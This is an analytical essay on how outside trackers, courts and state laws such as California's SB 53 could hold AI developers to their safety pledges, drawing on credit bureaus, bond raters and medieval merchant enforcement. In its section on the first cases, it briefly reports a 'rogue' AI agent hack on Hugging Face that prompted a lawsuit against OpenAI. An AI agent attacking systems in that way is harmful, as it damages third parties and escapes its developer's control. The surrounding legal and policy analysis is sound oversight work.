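Many other AI pledges have neither a date nor anything to count. In 2023 developers promised the White House that they would prioritise research on risks to society, without saying how much or by when. A promise to pause applies only once a model crosses some threshold, and the developer usually decides whether it has. When 2020 ended, anyone with a list of corporate emissions targets for that year could see which companies had said nothing about theirs. If a developer says nothing about an undated safety pledge, outsiders can't tell whether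 it has kept the pledge, broken it or not yet had to act on it.

A partial remedy might be regular reviews like SBTi's, which require companies to check every five years whether their targets still meet the current criteria and update them if they don't. An AI record-keeper could likewise ask each developer to state on a fixed date whether every pledge is still in force, whether its conditions have been met and what evidence supports the answer. Five years between reviews would be much too long, as would 24 months to submit a framework, since Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than a year.

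The small number of leading AI developers makes their pledges much easier to track. The Net Zero Tracker needs volunteers to follow almost 2,000 companies, but one diligent person could compare every new AI safety framework with the version it replaces. Several news outlets also covered Anthropic's decision to weaken its promise to pause, whereas the press overlooked 85 of the 88 failed climate targets. Yet Anthropic hasn't restored the promise. This is only one case, and a weakened promise isn't the same as a missed target, but it suggests that the awareness Lu and colleagues call for may not be enough.

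An AI validator would also depend more on each company because it would have so few to watch, and the companies would know this. SBTi could remove any one of its 11,600 companies and lose less than 0.01% of its members. If nine AI developers split a validator's costs equally, the validator would lose 11% of its income by delisting one.

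## Errors, appeals and lawsuits against raters

A validator that depends on nine clients has a strong reason to overlook a broken pledge. It can also mistakenly blame a developer that kept its word. Both errors weaken the incentive to keep pledges, because a penalty deters cheating only if cheats are more likely than honest parties to suffer it.

Suppose a developer can save 4 units by skipping a promised test, and a public finding that it broke its pledge would cost it 10. The rater catches 60% of developers that skip the test and wrongly blames 10% of those that run it. Skipping the test raises the developer's expected loss from public findings from 1 to 6. That increase of 5 is more than the 4 it would save, so it runs the test. If the rater wrongly blamed 30% of honest developers, the increase would be only 3, and the developer would skip the test.

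In general, let *b* be the chance that a guilty party gets the blame, *a* the chance that an innocent one does, *L* the loss from being blamed and *g* the gain from cheating. Honesty pays when

(*b* − *a*) × *L* ≥ *g*

An extra percentage point of false blame therefore does as much damage as an extra percentage point of missed breaches. False blame also makes customers doubt the verdicts. If developers break 10 of every 100 pledges, the rater in the first example catches 6 breaches and wrongly reports 9 kept pledges as broken. Customers who know that 60% of its findings are wrong will ignore most of them, and *L* will shrink.

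The rater could insist on stronger proof, but then it would miss more breaches. If it wrongly blamed just 1% of innocent developers but caught just 30% of cheats, a developer would lose only 2.9 more by skipping the test, and so would skip it. An appeal can do better because it brings in new evidence. Suppose appeals clear 80% of the innocent developers the rater blamed, because they can produce their test records, and 10% of the guilty ones. A developer would then lose 5.2 more by skipping the test, and only a quarter of the remaining findings would be wrong.

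### How Americans correct their credit files

American credit bureaus handle a huge number of appeals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people the right to learn what is in their credit files and to dispute it, and Congress has since strengthened those rights.

A lender that refuses someone credit because of a credit report must tell the applicant so. The applicant can then get a free copy from the bureau and dispute any mistakes, according to Federal Trade Commission testimony to the Senate. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the applicant sends more information during that time. The lender that supplied the disputed entry must investigate too. The bureau must correct or delete any entry that it finds is wrong or can't verify. An applicant who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file. Most negative entries expire after seven years, and bankruptcies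 after ten.

An AI tracker could copy the deadline but should be careful about deleting findings it can't verify. A lender usually has records of a missed payment, whereas the developer may hold the only proof of whether it ran a safety test. If the tracker deleted every finding that the developer refused to help verify, secretive developers would have the cleanest records. The tracker could instead mark such findings as disputed and state what evidence would settle them.

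Most negative entries on US credit reports expire after seven years, which gives borrowers a second chance, much as paying compensation did for Maghribi agents. Seven years is a long time in AI, but deleting entries sooner would hide any pattern of broken promises. A tracker of AI safety pledges could keep each entry with its date and note when the developer remedied the breach.

### How often the files are wrong

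In 2012 the FTC studied the accuracy of credit files. Its researchers helped 1,001 randomly selected people check their reports from the three national bureaus and encouraged them to dispute mistakes that might affect their credit. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results:

| What happened | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially important error in at least one report | 262 | 26% |
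| Had a bureau change at least one report after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better credit-risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The last group might have been paying more for a car loan because of someone else's mistake. The bureaus kept files on about 200 million people, so 5% would be about 10 million.

The error rate looks lower if we count reports instead of people, since each person had three. A presentation on the Utah Legislature website puts the share of reports with an error big enough to affect the cost of credit at 2.2%, and describes the other 97.8% as "materially accurate". PERC (2017) reports a comparable rate of 0.5% from its own study, or a little over 1% after adjusting to match the FTC's dispute rate. Even a low rate produces several mistakes in a long record. The AI Safety Index has 333 entries, covering 37 indicators for each of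 nine companies, so if 2% were wrong it would contain about seven errors.

The FTC counted an error as confirmed only if a bureau changed the report, so the count depended partly on the bureaus' own judgment. About a year later, researchers interviewed 121 people who had disputed at least one entry without getting it changed. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau was right, but 84 still thought their files were wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up. Forty-nine of the 121 said nobody had told them the outcome, though some may have forgotten a letter. Of the 56 who remembered getting a notice, 29 said it contained no explanation, and a bureau that gives no reasons is unlikely to persuade anyone. Corrections usually lasted, with only two of 202 people finding that a deleted entry had returned.

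Critics of the system object mainly to how bureaus investigate disputes. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, reported that the bureaus passed about 85% of disputes to whoever supplied the data, often without the documents the consumer sent. A lender can then "verify" a mistake by checking it against the same faulty record. An AI tracker would have a similar problem if it sent an appeal back to the person who made the original finding. Someone else should review the appeal and see everything the developer submitted.

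### When a rated company can sue

The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects people, not companies. A company that thinks a rater has wronged it can sue for defamation. In the United States, the company must generally show that the rater published a false statement about it, was at fault for the mistake and harmed its reputation.

A pure opinion isn't defamatory, because nobody can prove it false. But the Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a writer can't escape liability by adding "in my opinion" to a claim that implies a false fact. A tracker expresses an opinion when it gives a developer a D for its safety culture, but it states a fact when it reports that the developer skipped its biological-weapons tests. Specific findings about broken pledges are more useful to customers than overall grades, but they carry more legal risk.

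The defendant in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) grew out of Lewis Tappan's Mercantile Agency. Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. In fact, a former Greenmoss employee had filed. A 17-year-old whom the agency paid to read court records had confused the two, and nobody had checked with Greenmoss. The agency sent the subscribers a correction about a week later but refused to give Greenmoss their names. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

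The Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four. The majority thought that a confidential report to five subscribers did not concern the public and deserved less protection than a newspaper article. A court could therefore award damages for the agency's honest mistake without proof of actual loss. An AI safety tracker that publishes its findings to everyone would have a much stronger defence. A tracker that sold confidential reports to subscribers would solve its funding problem, as the judge in the law merchant model did, but might lose some of that protection. Such a tracker could still argue that the safety of a leading AI model concerns the public, however few people read the report.

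Public figures face a harder test because they must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts would probably treat the leading AI developers as public figures in disputes about safety. Masnick (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Decides Not To Destroy The First Amendment Just Yet* that the Supreme Court turned down an appeal that could have let it reconsider this rule. Trackers outside the United States may have less protection. In England, for example, the publisher generally has to prove that what it wrote was true.

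The actual-malice rule protects honest mistakes, but it doesn't get them corrected quickly. *Judge Tosses $3.8B Defamation Suit by Trump Media vs. Washington Post* (Nover, 2026) describes the newspaper's victory over President Trump's media company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Post had corrected its article in May 2026, three years after publishing it, because evidence in the case showed that Trump Media had not paid a $240,000 fee the article described. The company said it might appeal. A tracker could likewise win in court even if it left a false finding against a developer uncorrected for three years.

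### The bond raters' defence

Bond raters have long argued that a rating is an opinion about the future and that the First Amendment protects it like a newspaper editorial. When a Colorado school district sold bonds without hiring Moody's, Moody's published an article that gave the bonds a "negative outlook", and the district sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's on First Amendment grounds because the phrase was too vague to be proven false.

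The free-speech defence is weaker when a rater has worked privately for the seller. In 2009 a federal judge in New York let investors sue Moody's and S&P over high ratings on a fund that later collapsed. The raters had given those ratings to a select group of investors, so the judge did not treat them as speech to the public. The defence also doesn't cover fraud. The Justice Department accused S&P of inflating its ratings while telling investors the ratings were independent. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle that case and similar ones by states, without admitting it had broken the law.

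Those investors had lost money and could afford lawyers. If an AI evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model, the victims may be strangers who never read its report and would struggle to sue it. A developer that the evaluator wrongly blames would know whom to sue, so fear of lawsuits would push the evaluator towards clearing developers that deserve blame.

### The cost of winning

Suppose a lawsuit costs $2 million to defend, and each critical finding has a 3% chance of provoking one. A tracker that publishes ten such findings has about a 26% chance of being sued. A single suit could close a tracker with an annual budget of $1 million, even if all its findings were true.

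Many American states have laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics, known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). These laws typically let a defendant ask for early dismissal and recover legal fees if the request succeeds. But there is no federal version, and in 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that the Texas law doesn't apply in federal court. A company can therefore choose where to sue partly to avoid these laws.

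California's law helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised Elon Musk's social media company, X. X mainly accused the researchers of breaking its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and didn't sue for defamation. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case and concluded that X had sued "in order to punish" the group for its criticism, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024). The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that he also rejected X's attempt to avoid the high standard for defamation by making a contract claim. Embedded AI evaluators may not be able to rely on this ruling, because they negotiate and sign confidentiality terms that a court may be more willing to enforce.

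### X's lawsuits against Media Matters

On 16 November 2023, Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, reported that X had placed advertisements for Apple, IBM and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts. Several companies paused their advertising, partly because of Elon Musk's posts, and Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit" against Media Matters.

X sued Media Matters in federal court in Texas four days after the article appeared, accusing it of manufacturing the pairings and presenting them as routine. X subsidiaries then sued in Ireland and Singapore. The Singapore claim was for $26 million in lost advertising revenue, according to *S’pore High Court halts defamation suit filed by X Corp* (Lum, 2026).

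By July 2025 Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). That is about $9 million a year, or roughly 41% of the group's 2024 revenue. The total also includes the cost of government investigations. Texas, Missouri and the FTC had demanded information from Media Matters, and federal judges blocked all three demands as probable retaliation for the group's speech. The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

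Media Matters laid off a dozen people in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and made further layoffs in 2026 (Darcy, *Media Matters’ Musk Mayhem*, 2026). It also reportedly reduced its criticism of Musk and the FTC (Fox News, 2025). Settlement talks failed after Musk's team demanded a full retraction, the group's assets and its dissolution, according to The Advocate.

A lawsuit can also force a watchdog to give its files to the company it criticised. X won an order for the names and addresses of every Media Matters donor (Knight First Amendment Institute, brief supporting Media Matters), though an appeals court put that order on hold in October 2024. In April 2026 the Texas judge ordered the group to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). An AI tracker that relied on confidential tips from a developer's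 staff could face similar demands.

In December 2025 an appeals court lifted an order that had blocked X's foreign suits, saying that Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). The Irish case resumed, and by May 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether the Irish court should hear it. In June the Singapore judge ruled in *Twitter Asia Pacific Pte Ltd v Media Matters for America* (Low, 2026) that the dispute belonged in Texas. In the Texas case, the two sides have exchanged more than 400,000 documents, and the judge has moved the trial from October 2026 to 29 March 2027, more than three years after the article appeared. By June 2026 no court had decided whether the article was accurate.

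X may still win, and its question about method is fair. A genuine picture of an advertisement beside a Nazi post can still mislead readers about how often this happens. Similarly, an AI evaluator that finds a dangerous answer should report how many attempts it took.

Media Matters is a partisan group with far more money than most AI trackers, and few executives are as willing to sue as Musk. But Musk also controls xAI, which the Future of Life Institute gave one of three failing grades in its summer 2026 Index. The Media Matters article coincided with a loss of business, and AI trackers may face more lawsuits if their findings start to drive away developers' customers.

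### OpenAI's subpoenas

AI watchdogs have already faced legal demands from a developer. On 19 August 2025, a man brought legal papers from OpenAI to Tyler Johnston's home. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). The papers included a subpoena, which can demand evidence from people who aren't part of a lawsuit. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others.

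Earlier that month OpenAI had served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, one for Encode and one for him personally (Krietzberg, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, 2025). At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Several called the demands too broad and a form of intimidation.

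OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were a routine part of the lawsuit Musk had brought against the company. Encode had sided with Musk in that case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Kwon also said OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin.

OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was funding its critics, but it could have done so without demanding The Midas Project's communications with journalists. Some of the groups it subpoenaed were also unlikely to have his funding. One of them, the campaign group Ekō, said it had no support from Musk and had spent much of the previous year campaigning against him. Whatever OpenAI intended, a one-person watchdog that spends a month answering a subpoena loses that month for its own work.

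### When a reply becomes a veto

A tracker can avoid some disputes by letting companies respond before it publishes. Stanford researchers did this with their draft transparency scores, and the corrections they received suggest that raters miss a lot when they work alone.

The Future of Life Institute takes corrections through its questionnaire and an email address. Its published method doesn't mention an appeal to anyone outside the panel or a deadline for answering complaints. The experts justify their grades in writing, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a developer can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered its average. If one of the seven experts gave an F instead of a B in a domain, the average for that domain would fall by 0.43 points, more than the gap between a C and a C+.

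A right to reply becomes a veto when the company can block a finding's publication or delay it indefinitely. A two-week deadline for comments avoids this if the tracker then publishes whatever the company does. If each new objection restarts the two weeks, the company can delay a report until nobody cares about it. Redactions can also become a veto if the company alone decides what to remove. OpenAI's ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is a veto over that subject, even if Transluce can write freely about everything else.

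A developer can also have a veto in practice, because an evaluator may drop a finding if it expects to lose its access or face a ruinous lawsuit. Developers could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance to take disputes about their records to an independent arbitrator, as diamond dealers do, and not to sue over honest mistakes. In return, the tracker would promise to show them the evidence, publish their replies and correct proven errors within 30 days. A developer that refused those terms could still sue, but customers could see that it had turned down a quicker way to clear its name.

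## Why states took over enforcement, and what that predicts for AI pledges

Developers and trackers could take their disputes to a private arbitrator, but public courts eventually took over much of the work that private bodies did for merchants. Economists disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different forecasts for AI safety pledges.

### The cost of checking

Milgrom and colleagues think state courts saved traders from having to query a private judge before every deal. A court that can seize a cheat's goods or jail him can punish him even if his future partners don't know what he did.

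In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, a query costs 0.33. Suppose a court and a jail cost 200 a season to run, however many traders use them. The private judge is cheaper for a hundred traders, who spend 33 a season on queries, but a thousand traders would spend 330 and save money by paying 200 in taxes instead. On this account, the state could do the judge's job for less once enough traders shared the cost. Milgrom and colleagues add that a full comparison would have to allow for corrupt officials. And if Edwards and Ogilvie are right that the Champagne fairs had public courts from the start, the state did not take over from private judges there.

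If this explanation is right, traders should stop buying records once courts can collect debts. The explanation gives little reason to expect states to take over enforcement of AI pledges, because anyone can already read the AI Safety Index for free.

### When a town answered for its merchants

Greif's explanation begins with collective responsibility, which needed neither a private judge nor an impartial state. *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, part of his 2006 book, describes how medieval towns held all of another town's merchants liable for one merchant's debts. If a Pisan failed to repay a Florentine, Florence's court asked Pisa's court to make him pay. If Pisa's court refused, Florence's court could seize the goods of any Pisan in Florence. A lender only had to know who the borrower was and where he came from. Pisa's judges favoured their own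 citizens, but had reason to treat foreigners fairly because Pisan merchants would suffer if they didn't.

In 1238, a woman named Beatrice told the Florentine court that the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and the court let her retaliate against Pisans. Two honest courts could easily disagree about such a claim. In Greif's model, these conflicts have to be costly, because otherwise each court would gain by lying. But they end after a while, and trade resumes.

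Growing trade then undermined the system. In larger towns merchants knew fewer of their fellow citizens, so a cheat could more easily lie about where he came from. At the St Ives fair in 1275, merchants from Leicester protested that they shouldn't have to answer for Thomas Coventry because he had never belonged to their community. Coventry then turned up and admitted he was from Leicester.

Rich merchants had the most to lose from collective responsibility, because foreign courts could seize the goods they kept abroad. They also needed it least, since people would lend to them on their personal reputations. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most cities in several Italian regions agreed to abolish the system.

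What replaced collective responsibility for debts depended on the ruler. England abolished it in 1275, but lawmakers acknowledged in a statute of 1283 that merchants were growing poorer because they had no quick way to recover their money. The practice also continued after it was abolished. Of 159 letters on economic matters that the mayor of London sent between 1360 and 1370, 55 still reflect it. Germany had no central ruler who could offer an alternative, and creditors there hired armed lords to make towns pay. Nuremberg was involved in at least 200 of these feuds between 1404 and 1438.

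Greif's account implies that successful companies will want public rules once other companies' misconduct starts to hurt them. Anthropic endorsed California's AI safety law before it passed, which is consistent with this, though it may simply have thought the law was good. The English case also suggests that public enforcement may not be ready when private enforcement fails.

### Which deals suit a court

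Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, ask which deals a community can enforce better than a court. In their model, traders stand around a circle, and the distance between two of them represents differences in location, knowledge or background. Traders close together meet more often and hear more about each other, so a cheat risks losing business. A court doesn't depend on gossip, but lawsuits cost money, and a judge who doesn't know the trade may reject a valid claim.

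In their numerical example, an honest trader earns 1 from a basic deal and the victim of a cheat loses 0.5, so a court awards the victim 1.5 to make up the difference. The court accepts only 45% of valid claims, so a valid claim is worth 0.675 on average. Suing costs 1, so the victim doesn't sue. If the deal is twice as large, the claim is worth 1.35 and he does. The cheat then expects to lose more than the extra 0.8 he made by cheating. Courts therefore suit large deals, while communities suit smaller ones between people who share many acquaintances.

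Masten and Prüfer think better ships gradually shifted trade towards deals suited to court enforcement. The largest merchant ships of the early Middle Ages carried less than 75 tons. By 1600 some carried more than 1,000, and merchants were selling many more kinds of goods in many more ports. Courts became more useful to them, even if the courts hadn't improved. In China and India, where ships stayed smaller and more goods travelled overland, merchants relied on family and guild networks for much longer, even though states there were often stronger. That counts against the idea that courts took over as soon as governments were powerful enough, although Europe and Asia differed in many ways besides shipping.

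The model also predicts that courts weaken community enforcement. If Bruno knows that a court will make Carlo pay, he may trade with Carlo despite hearing that he cheated Adela, so Carlo loses less business by cheating her. A hospital with a strong contract might likewise buy from an AI developer that has broken its safety pledges. Community enforcement doesn't weaken courts in the same way, and when judges often miss cheating in large deals, the fear of losing future business can provide the rest of the deterrence.

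Safety pledges are more like the large deals. A disaster could cost billions, most of the possible victims know nothing about the developer, and a judge might struggle to tell whether a test was adequate. These are reasons to use courts and expert evaluators together. But in this model, cheating can hurt only the traders, so it can't show how well either system protects third parties.

### What happened to credit bureaus and bond raters

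American courts could collect debts long before Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, yet lenders kept paying for credit reports. Milgrom and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for this. Masten and Prüfer's fits better, because a small debt is rarely worth a lawsuit.

The Act of 1970 left the credit bureaus in private hands but made them investigate disputed entries. In return, it largely protected them from defamation suits by the people in their files, unless they acted with malice. It also let consumers sue bureaus that broke the new rules. A law could offer AI trackers a similar bargain without waiting for each developer to agree.

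American regulators relied on bond raters' grades long before they supervised the raters. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began deciding which raters' grades counted under its rules for brokers. Congress did not set up a system for supervising the raters until 2006. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to inspect the raters annually and to remove ratings from their own rules.

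Raters had become so necessary that they could defeat part of the 2010 law meant to discipline them. That part made raters liable as experts if an issuer included their grades in its offering documents, so they refused to let issuers include them. SEC rules required those grades for many bonds backed by car loans and similar debts. Sales of new ones stalled, and the SEC quickly agreed not to enforce the requirement.

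| Private arrangement | What the state did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Collective responsibility in England | Replaced it with royal courts | It faded slowly |
| Credit bureaus | Adopted them, with rules on accuracy | Three private bureaus dominate |
| Bond raters | Entrenched them, then regulated them | Three private raters dominate |

Private scoring survived in both modern cases, so AI trackers and evaluators will probably survive new laws too.

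### Turning a framework into a duty

California was the first American state to make AI developers follow their own safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

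SB 53 also sets a deadline that the White House commitments lacked. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model, so a report that appears six weeks after launch is now a violation. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

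Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. This helps enforce pledges that have no obvious victim, because an employee who knows about a skipped test can report it without having been harmed by it. But California's public records law exempts these reports, along with companies' reports of safety incidents, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous summaries. State officials may therefore know which developer had a serious incident when its customers do not, whereas a credit bureau tells lenders which borrowers failed to pay.

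Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about 18 hours. A developer that could make $10 million by skipping a promised test would profit from doing so unless the court found at least ten violations.

| Law | Must a developer follow its own framework? | Who enforces it? | Maximum penalty |
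|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Indirectly | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
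| Federal law | No | Nobody | None |

As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to write and follow a safety framework. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still obey the Act. The possible fines are also much larger. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined 3% of that, or €600 million.

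### The first cases

In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), a private watchdog called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law demands so little. A developer can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

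Nine months later California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It blames missing safeguards for the attack on Hugging Face (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Deception and public nuisance claims long predate SB 53, and a state can bring them without it.

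Other states reacted to the same attack. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that want the company to explain the breach. California served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). All these officials were responding to an attack with a known victim, and they may pay much less attention to a skipped test that harms nobody.

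California is preparing for more cases. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, is "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office is hiring in-house AI expertise. This expertise could reduce the mistakes that Masten and Prüfer expect from courts with no special knowledge of a trade.

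### Attempts to override state law

Congress could still pass a law that overrides these state duties, including those in SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes two later attempts to override state AI laws, a clause proposed for the annual defence bill and an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed the clause. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

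Some members of Congress want stronger federal rules instead. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to put their most advanced models through a government testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that didn't.

### When a safety claim is false

A developer can break the law with a false safety claim even where no statute covers its framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power for decades against companies that broke their privacy promises. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating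 a 2012 privacy order. States can often seek penalties for a first offence. California's consumer laws allow up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can be large if a court counts each customer as a separate violation.

These laws work best against a developer that claims to have run a test it skipped. A broken promise about the future is harder to punish, because the company can say it made the promise sincerely. If the company openly withdraws a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, its later statements may be accurate.

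Anthropic's 2026 filing for a share offering puts some of its safety claims under stricter rules. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over an important false statement or misleading omission in the filing, without proving that it intended to deceive them. Courts tend to dismiss vague assurances, such as being "committed to safety", as sales talk. But Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models, is much more specific. It is partly a forecast, and a forecast can mislead investors if the company had no reasonable basis for it. American law gives listed companies' forecasts special protection, but not in an initial public offering.

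The threat of such lawsuits may already have made Anthropic more open, since Zinner found no separate announcement of that decision.

Investors who sue over a lie can recover only what they lost. If 50 million shares sell at $100 and fall to $90 when the lie comes to light, the buyers could claim up to $500 million, far more than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. If the price doesn't fall, they can claim nothing. Lu and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices when companies missed their climate targets. Skipping a safety test could raise profits by bringing a launch forward. Securities law protects the developer's investors, but a broken safety pledge may harm only people who don't own its shares.

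### Will companies promise less?

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its framework but places few requirements on what the framework promises. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the risks of using models internally. It can reduce its legal risk by replacing "we will pause" with "we will consider pausing".

Suppose a precise promise brings a developer $300,000 worth of goodwill, and there is a 40% chance that the developer will later break it. The developer makes the promise if there is no fine for breaking it, but a $1 million fine would cost $400,000 on average, so it would choose vaguer words. A larger fine would make the remaining promises more reliable, but would also discourage more companies from making precise promises.

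Some of the timing fits this prediction, since Anthropic's weaker policy took effect less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed the law, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a risky model. A $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. SB 53 was probably not the main reason for either change, though the companies' lawyers may have welcomed the looser wording.

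The law may also lead companies to cover more subjects in their frameworks. Three of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set no capability thresholds, and SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds. Companies will most likely write longer frameworks with fewer firm commitments. Researchers could check this by comparing how frameworks change at companies above and below the $500 million limit, although there are few companies to compare.

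The EU's approach gives companies less reason to weaken their promises, because they have the same duty to reduce serious risks however little they promise. California could get a similar effect by adding a few minimum commitments to SB 53, such as completing certain tests before every release.

### What would prove the forecast wrong

The history of credit bureaus and bond raters suggests that private scoring of AI developers will lead to public enforcement and continue alongside it. Trackers and evaluators would still find broken pledges, and officials would punish some of them.

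That forecast would be wrong if trackers documented several clear violations of frameworks in California and New York by the end of 2029 and neither state acted on any of them. It would also be wrong if Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal duty to replace them. As with the Maghribi traders, a lack of lawsuits would prove little by itself, because fear of being sued may be deterring violations.

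If government inspectors took over the work of private trackers and the trackers closed, the forecast would be right about public enforcement but wrong that private scoring would survive. AI pledges would have followed the same path as collective responsibility in England.

The private-enforcement view would be stronger if several developers got bad grades, lost customers and then delayed profitable models to honour pledges that no law covers, all without officials getting involved. There would then be much less reason to expect the state to take over.
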